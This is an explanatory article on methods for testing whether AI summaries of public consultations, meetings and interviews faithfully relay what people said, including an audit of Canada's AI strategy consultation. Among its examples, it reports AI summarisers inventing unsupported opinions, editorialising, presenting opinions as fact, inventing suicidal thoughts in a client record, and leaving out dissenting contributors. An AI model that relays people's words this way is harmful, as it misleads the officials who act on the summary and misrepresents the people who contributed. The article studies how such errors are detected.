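# Testing whether AI intermediaries faithfully transmit what humans said

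## What it means to relay people's words faithfully

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now condense and pass on much of what people tell public bodies. For example, a council might invite comments on a plan, and councillors might read only a model's two-page summary of thousands of responses. A relay is any step in which a language model summarises, rewrites or passes on people's words for readers who do not see the original. A contribution is one person's original words, such as a written comment, a speech, a turn in a meeting or an interview answer. A relay is faithful to the extent that readers understand from it what the contributors expressed. Readers can seldom tell whether a relay is faithful because they have only the model's text, so researchers have built tests that compare it with the original.

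*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve some goal. This includes relays but excludes talking to a voice assistant, which represents nobody else. The paper classifies these systems by features including how much the agent changes, how far it works without the sender's supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. Gmail's suggested replies, one of the paper's examples, leave the sender free to reject the wording. A consultation summary intervenes much more, because the model rewrites everything without the contributors' supervision and works for the institution that asked the questions.

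Some intermediaries alter messages on purpose. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chat system in which agents could, for example, remove emotional outbursts from a political argument and pass on its core. The paper calls such changes "modulation" and does not count them as errors. Fidelity is the right standard when the reader takes the text as a record of what other people said.

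In each setting, people contribute, a model condenses or rewrites what they said, and a reader acts on the result. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audits the consultation on Canada's national AI strategy, in which the government used several language models, with human review, to process more than 64,600 responses. *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (Consultation Guru, 2026) describes Dembrane, a meeting tool with which people record small-group conversations on their phones. The software transcribes the talk and picks out themes while everyone is still in the room, so the speakers can dispute its interpretation. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that asylum claimants in Britain may correct the record of their interview but cannot see or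 dispute the model's summary, which is what the decision maker reads.

Sometimes the reader and the contributor are the same person. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes online deliberation as a loop in which participants submit ideas, react to other people's, see a condensed picture of the whole discussion, and then submit more. A distortion in that picture can shape what people say next.

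### Ten comments on a street closure

Suppose a council asks ten residents about closing a street to cars. Six support it and three oppose it, though one of the three would accept the closure if the council allowed early deliveries. The tenth takes no side and asks only for a disabled parking bay. A model summarises their answers: "Residents welcomed the closure; a few raised practical concerns. A phased start would help."

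Nobody mentioned a phased start, so the relay's sentence about it is an unsupported addition, a statement that no contribution supports. The term includes opinions or advice that the model supplies. This addition is hard to classify because it names no speaker. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of errors in dialogue summaries, distinguishes an invented remark credited to a speaker from outside reasoning that the summariser adds. A councillor could read the sentence either way, and in both cases phasing appears to have come from the consultation.

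Omission means that the relay leaves out something someone contributed. The summary leaves out the parking bay and the delivery condition, unless a reader can guess them from "practical concerns". It also doesn't indicate that anyone opposed the closure.

That last gap affects stance, a person's position on a stated proposition, such as agree, neutral or disagree. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) treats a stance as preserved when the receiver recovers the same category that the sender intended. Stance drift is a difference between the stance a person expressed and the stance a reader recovers from the relay. The two outright opponents disagree with the proposition "the council should close the street to cars", but a reader of the summary would probably think they accept the closure and worry about details. A tester has to spell out the proposition, because the resident with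 the delivery condition disagrees with closing the street but agrees with closing it if early deliveries can continue.

"A few raised practical concerns" is literally true, since deliveries and parking are practical matters and "a few" is a loose but tolerable count. The problem is framing, which is selection and wording that steer how a reader understands a matter without changing the facts stated. Here the wording makes opposition sound like a logistical matter. Framing can't always be clearly separated from unsupported addition. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of model summaries of life-story interviews, describes a summary that interpreted an experience as showing "hatred for white people", which misrepresented the interviewee. This could be called framing, because the model was interpreting an experience the person had described, or an unsupported addition, because the model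 supplied the hatred.

Misattribution is crediting a statement to someone who did not make it. "Residents welcomed the closure" credits the residents as a group with the view of six of them. The person who wanted a parking bay had expressed no stance on the closure, so in their case this is misattribution rather than drift. Attribution matters more when speakers are named and answer to voters. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of European Parliament debates, treats it as a separate requirement because a summary can reproduce every argument accurately and still attribute one to the wrong politician.

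### Precision, recall and three ways of comparing texts

Two ratios underlie many of the tests. Precision is the share of the summary that comes from the source, and recall is the share of the source that reaches the summary:

precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = source points that appear in the summary ÷ all source points

The street summary contains three claims: residents welcomed the closure, a few raised practical concerns, and a phased start would help. The comments support the claim about concerns but not the one about phasing. They support the claim that residents welcomed the closure only if "residents" means "some residents", which makes precision 2/3. If it means residents in general, precision is 1/3.

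The comments contain four distinct points: support, opposition, acceptance if deliveries are early, and the parking bay. Only support clearly gets through, so recall is 1/4. A lenient tester who accepts "practical concerns" as covering both deliveries and parking would get 3/4. Counting people instead of points gives 6/10 on the strict reading and 8/10 on the lenient one. The two outright opponents count as missing in all four scores.

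Deleting the sentence about phasing would raise precision but leave recall unchanged, so a check for invented content cannot replace a check for omissions. Mahajan makes the same point about consultations, where a summary can be fluent and factually grounded yet leave out minority views. For a single contributor, the corresponding idea is coverage, or how far the summary reflects a given contribution.

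Both ratios require someone to decide whether two pieces of text match, and with thousands of comments that someone is usually a program. One method is embedding similarity. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

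For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the score is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Embedding models score how close two texts are in meaning, but the scores mostly reflect whether the texts share a topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked embedding models to find arguments for or against a given claim. With the best of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments in one test addressed the right claim from the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but on another test set the share of arguments with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. "Keep the street open to cars" could therefore be scored as close in meaning to "Residents welcomed the closure", and a coverage test built on such scores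 would count an opponent of the closure as represented.

Entailment is stricter, since one text entails another only if the truth of the first makes the second true. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, describes the standard task, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. With the comments as the premise, "A phased start would help" is neutral, which is enough to flag it.

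The result of an entailment check depends a good deal on how much text is compared at once. In an example from *SummaC* (2021), an entailment model that received a whole document and a whole summary wrongly gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. The paper's remedy is to compare individual sentences, keep the score of the best-matching source sentence for each summary sentence, and average those scores. This method suits a news article better than comments from ten residents, because a single enthusiastic comment may be enough to support "Residents welcomed the closure", and no pairwise comparison counts how many people agreed.

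Automated judges, models that score summaries in place of human raters, can address such questions more directly, often by answering a checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a question about whether a summary presents something only one participant expressed as a joint judgement. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes one about missing conditions that change how a reader would interpret the information. A judge that applied both questions sensibly should catch the inflated "residents" and the lost delivery condition.

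The usual evidence that judges apply them sensibly is agreement with human ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model score 1,600 summaries of news articles that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had already rated. Across four qualities, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The two panels had worked under different procedures, and Narayanan does not identify the cause of the split, but a claim that a judge agrees with humans still means little unless it specifies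 which humans.

Automated judges also disagree with each other. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries in 1,200 head-to-head match-ups. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yet all four ranked the summarising models in broadly similar order. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to compare two systems over hundreds of summaries, but a poor guide to whether the particular summary a councillor receives is sound.

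### Competing standards of fair space

A summary of the ten comments has limited space, and there are at least three defensible ways to divide it. Proportional space gives each group a share that matches its share of the contributions. Equal space gives every group the same amount. A third standard requires only that every view be mentioned at least once. Better measurement would not settle which of these standards is faithful.

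In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), Dash, Shandilya and colleagues defined the proportional and equal standards for programs that summarise by selecting existing posts, and declined to call either one better. One of their tests used 4,037 tweets about an allergy drug, 62% of them by women. One program picked 31 tweets by women and 19 by men, which matches the source exactly but fails the equal standard. Another picked 27 and 23, which is closer to equal but under-represents women by the proportional standard. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) applies both definitions to summaries that a model writes in its own words, and adds that users may set any other target they consider ideal.

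Grossi expresses the conflict between proportionality and inclusion mathematically. Suppose a platform can display only *k* ideas. It can reward proportionality by giving each participant 1 point for the first displayed idea they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, then choosing the set with the highest total. It can reward inclusion by counting the participants who approve of at least one displayed idea.

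Both scores work on the street closure if the summary has three sentences, each giving one group's case. We assume that residents approve of every sentence on their own side and no others, and we count the resident with the delivery condition among the three opponents.

| Sentences for supporters / opponents / parking bay | Proportional score | People with at least one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 / 0 | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 | 6 |
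| 2 / 1 / 0 | 6 × (1 + 1/2) + 3 = 12 | 9 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 10 |

The proportional score favours two sentences for the supporters, one for the opponents and silence about the parking bay. Counting people favours one sentence each, so a single resident gets as much room as six. Equal space happens to give the same answer at this length. With six sentences the two would part: equal space demands two per group, while four, one and one already mentions everybody. (Voting theorists have developed the proportional idea into guarantees for groups known as justified representation.)

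How fair a real system appears also depends on the standard used. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures whether a summary includes the same fraction of each side's distinct opinions, a standard related to equal space. If a summary of product reviews includes 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones, it leans negative, however many reviewers were on each side. By this measure, larger models were generally fairer, except in one model family. The results were very different when the researchers scored the same data for proportional representation.

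Some omission is unavoidable under any of these standards. Noveck (2026), in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, argues that every act of compression determines what disappears as well as what becomes visible, and wants summaries that people can trace back to the underlying evidence and that contributors can contest. A test has a narrower purpose, but its designers must still decide which omissions count as failures. Ramnath and colleagues treat invented content as a clear-cut matter and missing content as a grey area, because what a summary needs to include depends on its user. When their annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant, 29.7% failed if only leaving out an entire turn counted as a failure, and 73.4% failed if leaving out any detail did.

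In the street example, the model's summary would pass a rule that the majority's position must appear, but it would fail a rule that every request to the council must appear, because it leaves out the requests about deliveries and the parking bay. A council that still has to draw up the traffic order would presumably want the second rule.

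## Finding statements that nobody made

The phased start looks like the easiest fault in the street summary to catch, because anyone who reads the ten comments can see that nobody proposed it. Claim checking automates that reading. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares four current methods, which all follow the same basic procedure. A language model splits the summary into single claims, and a model then tests each claim against evidence. The usual score is the share of claims that pass, which is the precision ratio from the previous section.

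### From a summary to a score

*MaxIM* (2026) prompts a small model to split a text into complete sentences that each express one fact, use nouns instead of pronouns and together leave nothing out. A second model then tests whether the source entails each sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) also asks that the claims keep every name and not repeat one another. Repetition changes the score. If the splitter wrote the phasing claim twice, the street summary's score would fall from 2/3 to 2/4 even though the summary itself had not changed.

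Models are good at splitting factual prose into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader could not interpret alone. The model had also missed three claims. It is less settled how much context a claim should include. Too little makes it unclear what the claim refers to, but *Attributable by Construction* (2026) cites earlier work showing that adding too much can also make a claim impossible to verify. A splitter that expanded "A phased start would help" into "A phased start would help residents accept the closure" would add a purpose that the original did not state.

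The next step is to retrieve the comments that might support each claim, and the last is to test entailment. On the street summary the result looks like this:

| Claim | Closest comments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residents welcomed the closure | The six in favour | Passes, if "residents" means some residents |
| A few residents raised practical concerns | The requests about deliveries and parking | Passes |
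| A phased start would help | The request for early deliveries | Fails |

The supported share is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The third claim is unsupported because the resident who wanted early deliveries meant early in the day and said nothing about introducing the closure in stages.

Retrieval makes the first claim look better supported than it is. A search for comments resembling "Residents welcomed the closure" returns supportive comments first, so if the program forwards only the three best matches, the entailment model receives no opposing comments. A tester can give the model every comment when there are ten, but this is rarely practical when there are tens of thousands.

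### Checking by question and answer

Other methods turn the summary into questions. A model picks a phrase from the summary, such as "a phased start", writes a question that the phrase answers ("What would help?"), and answers that question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If the answers differ, the program flags the phrase. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) cites QAGS as an example.

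For the street closure, the comments might give the answer "early deliveries". This doesn't match the summary's answer, so the method would catch the addition. It makes different mistakes from an entailment check. The question "What did a few residents raise?" gets "practical concerns" from the summary and "deliveries and a parking bay" from the comments. A program that compares wording would reject this fair paraphrase. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) reports that exact matching likewise rejects faithful answers that use different words. "Who welcomed the closure?" gets "residents" both times, so the method misses the exaggeration. A model that always gives an answer can also hide that the source contains none.

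### How good the checkers are

The earliest metrics counted the words and short phrases that two texts shared. Malin and colleagues note that these counts agree weakly with human judgement, partly because they treat synonyms as different words. BERTScore later compared embeddings. Entailment and question-answering metrics followed, including FactCC, SummaC and QAFactEval. In 2024 MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4 at checking whether a source supports a statement.

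The main benchmark for checkers is now LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims caught ÷ all unsupported claims)

A checker could score high on plain accuracy without detecting any unsupported claims. In RAGTruth, the largest of the datasets, 15,102 of 16,371 claims are supported, so a program that approved every claim would have 92% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

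In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6% on the benchmark. About a year later, Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) reported 79.5% for their own system, which questions three models and accepts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The best published rival, nimble-v4-max, also scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore but do not claim a clear lead. Their system's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, and the top five published rivals score within about a point of one another.

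GauntletScore performed worse on speech than it did on average. Two of the 11 datasets consist of claims from summaries of meetings and broadcast interviews, which are the closest of the 11 to a public consultation. The system caught 72.7% of the unsupported claims about meetings and 58.1% of those about interviews. The interview set has 726 claims, of which 172 are unsupported. The system missed 72 of these and wrongly rejected about 48 of the 554 supported claims. One in eight of the 578 claims it approved were unsupported, compared with almost one in four in the whole set. That makes it a useful filter, but an official could not treat its approval of a claim as proof that somebody said it.

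Splitting a text into parts explains some of the system's gains and some of its losses. On news summaries several sentences long, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported items, while one of its component models, given each summary whole, caught 21. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same component model, often because it rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

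The human labels behind such scores are also flawed. Benchmarks generally assume that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Under that rule, the street summary fails outright instead of scoring 67%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether human annotators apply the rule. They had five models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared those judgements with the single label that people had given each summary. On two benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than the strict rule with all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

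In the part of LLM-AggreFact that excludes CNN news, 40% of the multi-sentence summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A human reviewer rechecked 28 of these sentences and found 22 unfaithful. A checker can therefore rank higher partly by accepting an otherwise sound text that contains a single bad sentence, such as the one about the phased start.

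This matters because models still add things their sources don't say. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tracks how often models hallucinate when summarising a supplied document. The rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Training aimed at the problem seems to help. In *MARCH* (2026), it raised a small Llama model's score from 57.1% to 85.2% on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether a model's answers stay within a supplied document.

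### Opinions that nobody voiced

"A phased start would help" is harder to check than an invented date because it is an opinion, and fact-checking tools tend to set opinions aside. Under the guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a statement of Tesla's quarterly revenue is verifiable, but "Tesla is very successful" is not. In ordinary use, GauntletScore lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. Leaving out opinions is sensible when checking whether statements are true of the world, but when checking a relay, it can remove the claim that most needs checking. If the phasing sentence is dropped as unverifiable, the street summary scores 2/2.

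The remedy is to test instead whether at least one resident said a phased start would help. The tester can determine this from the comments, whether or not phasing is a good idea. But the tester has to add the words "a resident said", because the summary's sentence names no speaker and a splitter that only rearranges the text will not add them.

Opinions can also enter through a single adjective. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters examine four AI assistants' answers to news questions. Among other things, the journalists looked for editorialising, meaning words that imply a view or value judgement absent from the cited source. Of 2,221 answers that drew on the broadcasters' content, or purported to, 141 (6%) had a significant problem of this kind. The rate for Google's Gemini was 11%.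 In one case, ChatGPT described Donald Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A checker could easily miss this if the source reported criticism of the tariffs, because the wording would sound like a fair gloss. The study tested free assistants answering news questions in mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of how often consultation summaries go wrong.

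In a subtler case from the same study, Microsoft's Copilot was asked what NATO does and presented an opinion as fact, stating that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. The politician Alexandr Vondra had expressed that opinion in a Czech Radio interview, which was Copilot's source. A checker that finds Vondra's words in the transcript may approve the claim, although his saying it does not establish that it is true.

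Some statements that nobody made are plausible inferences. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of two people arguing over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls him "their son", which is likely, but neither of them says so. Such "circumstantial inferences" made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, another language model of the time, compared with 1% for the older summariser BART. These models are dated, and the proportions may have changed. The difficulty of detecting such inferences is more lasting, because the better an inference fits the record, the more it resembles something the record supports. Existing entailment and question-answering metrics detected these errors poorly, and prompts designed to find them worked better.

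How much an inference matters depends on the setting. Guessing that two people are parents is usually harmless, but Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is not. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who checked a transcription tool's output and found that it reported suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. It is unclear whether the tool drew an inference or made an error, but the client's file would have been wrong either way.

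### Debate over ambiguous sentences

Some claims are faithful to the source on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and classed 131 of them (17%) as ambiguous in this way. Implicit reasoning caused 29% of the ambiguities, and most of the rest came from words with more than one meaning or from material taken out of context. The claim "Residents welcomed the closure" would also be ambiguous.

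The researchers also built a checker in which four copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful. Two start from the position that it is and two from the position that it isn't, regardless of what the model would have concluded unprompted. They argue for up to three rounds, reading one another's reasons and changing their answers if persuaded. If they still disagree, more copies read the arguments and vote.

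On meeting summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 68.2% with a single model to 75.1% with a debate. A debate without assigned positions reached only 69.1%, so most of the gain came from making some agents argue a position they might not have chosen. Running three debates in parallel and pooling the agents' votes raised accuracy to 78.1%. On interview summaries, one debate raised it from 56.2% to 66.6%. Debate also produced more false alarms, since an agent told to find fault will sometimes find it in a sound summary.

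The arguments also helped detect ambiguity. A model that read them and labelled a sentence ambiguous when both sides had made a sound case reached 71.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 59.3% for a model that had only a list of ambiguity types. Guessing gives 50%, so the first model is accurate enough to choose which sentences a person should look at, but not to replace that person. Koupaee and colleagues found that every checker agreed better with the human labels once they removed the ambiguous sentences, so some of a checker's apparent errors are defensible answers to questions that have two.

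### Where strictness comes from

Someone still has to decide how much inference a summary may contain. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* shows how much the wording of that decision matters. In the experiment, people had already labelled summaries of chats and meetings as consistent or inconsistent with the original. A model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions and revised it once after seeing 46 labelled examples. A summary passed only if the judge answered yes to every question. On 100 other summaries, the checklist passed 40 of the 51 consistent ones and caught 40 of the 49 inconsistent ones.

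The researchers then asked the model to review its checklist for gaps and ambiguities, this time without any human labels. In the first round, the model added three questions, including one about misleading omissions. It also changed the main question, which had accepted any claim that was "a reasonable reading" of the conversation, to require the conversation to have "clearly implied" the claim. With the same judge and summaries, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell to 54.9% (28 of 51). After a second round, the checklist caught two more inconsistent summaries than before the review but also rejected ten more consistent ones.

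This is partly because errors accumulate across questions. If ten questions each wrongly fail 5% of good summaries, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good summaries pass all ten, even though each question looks reasonable on its own.

The choice of judge mattered far less than the checklist. In a separate task with planted errors, changing the checklist moved the pass rate for correct reports from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by a few points. All the judges were Claude models, so a wider mix might differ more. A council that finds its automated judge too harsh or too lenient should probably read the checklist before it replaces the model. It should also ask for both the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, because one can be high while the other is low.

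The lenient checklist may still have been wrong for a consultation. The human annotators had accepted brief interpretive remarks, such as what a set of ratings suggests, and the first checklist learned to accept them too. That is reasonable in a chat between friends, but in the street summary it might allow "residents would prefer a gradual approach" as a reasonable reading of the request about deliveries. A consultation could instead be lenient about paraphrase and strict about recommendations, with a separate question for each so that one can be tightened without affecting the other.

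### A perfect score without the opponents

Claim checking starts from what the summary contains, however strict the checklist, so it can miss what the summary leaves out. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* told the model writing its original checklist that leaving information out was fine. The later question about misleading omissions covers only gaps that distort something the summary states. Mahajan's audit of the Canadian consultation found summaries with high precision and low recall, meaning that what they included was mostly accurate but they left out much of what people said.

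Suppose the council's model had written, "Six residents supported the closure, and one asked for a disabled parking bay." This summary omits the three residents who objected. But the comments entail both of its claims, and it contains no recommendation, loaded adjective or loose use of "residents", so it scores 100% whether the tester averages the claims or requires every one to pass.

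## Finding contributors who were left out

To find the three missing opponents, a tester has to start from the contributions and measure how close the summary comes to each one. Mahajan does this with embedding similarity. A contribution's coverage score is its similarity to the closest sentence of the summary:

c(i) = the highest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), cos(eᵢ, s₂), …, cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the vector for person i's contribution, and s₁ to sⱼ are the vectors for the summary's sentences. Only the highest value counts, so one closely matching sentence is enough for a high score, even if the rest of the summary is about something else.

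Suppose the street summary has one sentence about the supporters and another about the parking bay. With invented but plausible similarities, the scores might be:

| Residents | Similarity to sentence on support | Similarity to sentence on parking | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six supporters | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Three opponents | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| One who wants a parking bay | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

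Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. The average here is 0.76 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the cut-off is about 0.69. The three opponents fall below it.

That only works if the embedding model places opposing statements some distance from supporting ones, but embeddings depend largely on topic. If the opponents also scored 0.80, the cut-off would rise to 0.79 and the audit would flag nobody.

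### Measuring the whole distribution

Coverage scores ignore how much of the summary each group gets. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. Imagine the contributions as piles of earth on a map of meanings, and the summary's sentences as equal-sized holes that together hold all the earth. The distance reflects the cheapest way to fill the holes. Mahajan uses the version that squares each distance:

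W₂ = √(lowest possible average of the squared distances moved)

A real map has many dimensions, but a line is enough to show the method. In this example, the six supporters are at 0, the parking request is at 1, the three opponents are at 2, and the summary has three sentences.

| Sentences for supporters / parking bay / opponents | Wasserstein distance | Residents with an exactly matching sentence |
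|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 / 0 | 1.14 | 6 |
| 2 / 0 / 1 | 0.32 | 9 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.55 | 10 |

In the second row, the supporters and opponents all fit at their own positions. Only the parking request has to move, by one step, so the average squared distance is 1/10 and its square root is 0.32. In the third row, each sentence has room for only 3⅓ residents, so some supporters have to move towards the parking sentence.

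A summary therefore scores better on Wasserstein distance when it allots space proportionally, and better on the coverage score when it gives everyone at least one sentence. An auditor who uses both is applying two standards of fairness, which may give conflicting results for the same summary.

### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

Mahajan applied both measures to two of the eight topics in Canada's consultation: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. Mahajan excluded French responses, responses under five words, near-duplicates and material judged irrelevant. This left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics.

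The official summaries appear in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a report by ISED, the federal department responsible for innovation and industry. It summarises each topic in six sentences. The trust summary includes calls for transparency, audits and oversight bodies, lists worries such as bias and job losses, and notes that many people were strongly sceptical of generative AI.

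A coverage score of 0.5 means little by itself, so Mahajan compared the summaries with a random baseline. A program drew six participants at random, treated their responses as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. It did this 2,000 times for each topic.

| April 2026 results | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
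| Average coverage, random participants | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Official summary relative to random | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Wasserstein distance, official summary | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Wasserstein distance, random participants | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Participants classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

On these figures, six randomly chosen responses represented the public better than the official summary did, but a revision of the paper seems to reverse this result. In another abstract of the same paper, published on the research website The Living Library, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although the statistical significance of the difference depended on the embedding model. This abstract appears to be the later one, because it correctly gives the number of people as 2,861, whereas the April abstract gives the number of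 respondents as 5,253, which is the number of responses.

Length is a likely reason for the reversal. In the April audit, each random participant supplied a whole response, which combined their answers to up to three questions, while the official summary supplied single sentences. A response that touches on all three questions can resemble other people's responses in more ways than a sentence about one question can.

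Randomly drawn participants also write like other participants, and embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. A member of the public might write "I don't trust these companies", while an official summary refers to "risk-based certification standards". Mahajan describes a check in which a model rewrites the official summary in a different style before it is scored, but the paper's main results do not include the rewritten version's performance.

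The April comparison was also weaker than it looked. On both topics, the official summaries' average coverage was about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random results followed a bell curve, about 2% of draws would do as badly, yet Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1%. The Wasserstein results were only 0.8 standard deviations worse than the random average on trust and 1.6 on the other topic. On the same assumption, about a fifth of the random draws on trust would have done worse than the official summary.

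### Who fell below the cut-off

The overall share of excluded participants is a poor measure of how well a summary represents people. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, and Mahajan found 16.9% and 15.3%. If a better summary raised everyone's score by 0.1, the cut-off would also rise by 0.1 and the same people would count as excluded.

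Changing the cut-off confirms this. A bell curve puts 31% of people more than half a standard deviation below the average, and Mahajan found 31.8% for education and 26.4% for trust. It puts 2.3% more than two standard deviations below, and Mahajan found 1.6% for education and 4.6% for trust.

The spread of exclusion across groups is more informative. A program sorted the responses into clusters with similar embeddings, nine for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then named each cluster after reading its ten most central responses. These are the 11 clusters for which the main paper gives exclusion rates:

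| Cluster | Topic | Responses | Classed as excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
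| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | Trust | 584 | 1.7% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| AI integration in education systems | Education | 357 | 0.3% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among people who criticise, distrust or reject AI. Four of the six worst-covered clusters fit that description, and the order of the clusters was the same at every cut-off tested. The revised abstract makes a narrower claim, that coverage is low mainly for criticism of educational technology and for distrust of technology and oversight.

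But some sceptical groups were rarely excluded. Only 0.7% of the cluster sceptical about AI in education counted as excluded. The trust topic had a similar cluster of 415 responses, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness". The published figures imply that this cluster and one other had only ten excluded people between them, so its rate was at most 2.4%.

Half the responses in the cluster named "Trust through transparency and regulation" counted as excluded, even though the official summary opens with the claim that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. The name was based on only ten of the cluster's 251 responses, so it may describe the rest poorly. Or the score may reflect something other than opinion, such as length or style. Either way, the divide between included and excluded responses doesn't neatly match the one between supporters and dissenters.

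The low rate for sceptics of AI in education might not mean that the summary included their views. The official education summary calls for AI education throughout school and university. A response objecting to AI in classrooms is on much the same topic, so an embedding model could score the two as close. Mahajan calls low coverage necessary but not sufficient for exclusion, since a summary may fairly turn "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into a concern about job losses. But low coverage isn't necessary either, because an opponent whose comment resembles a supportive sentence can be left out and still get a high score.

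Some unevenness between clusters was also inevitable. The program built the clusters from the same embeddings that produced the coverage scores, and six sentences cannot be close to every part of such a varied set of responses. The audit would be more convincing if it showed how well other summaries covered the same clusters. An exclusion rate of 88.1% would be more worrying if a careful human summary had a rate of 20% than if it had a rate of 85%.

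The summaries' text gives some direct support for the two worst cases. Mahajan says the critics of educational technology raised data exploitation and corporate capture, and the official education summary mentions neither. In a separate check of how that summary handled disagreements between three pairs of very different clusters, GPT-4o-mini found both sides represented in two pairs. In the third, it found only the case for workforce skills and nothing from the critics of educational technology. The summary on trust describes oversight bodies as essential, which is an odd way to represent people who distrust that oversight.

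### Short and unusual answers

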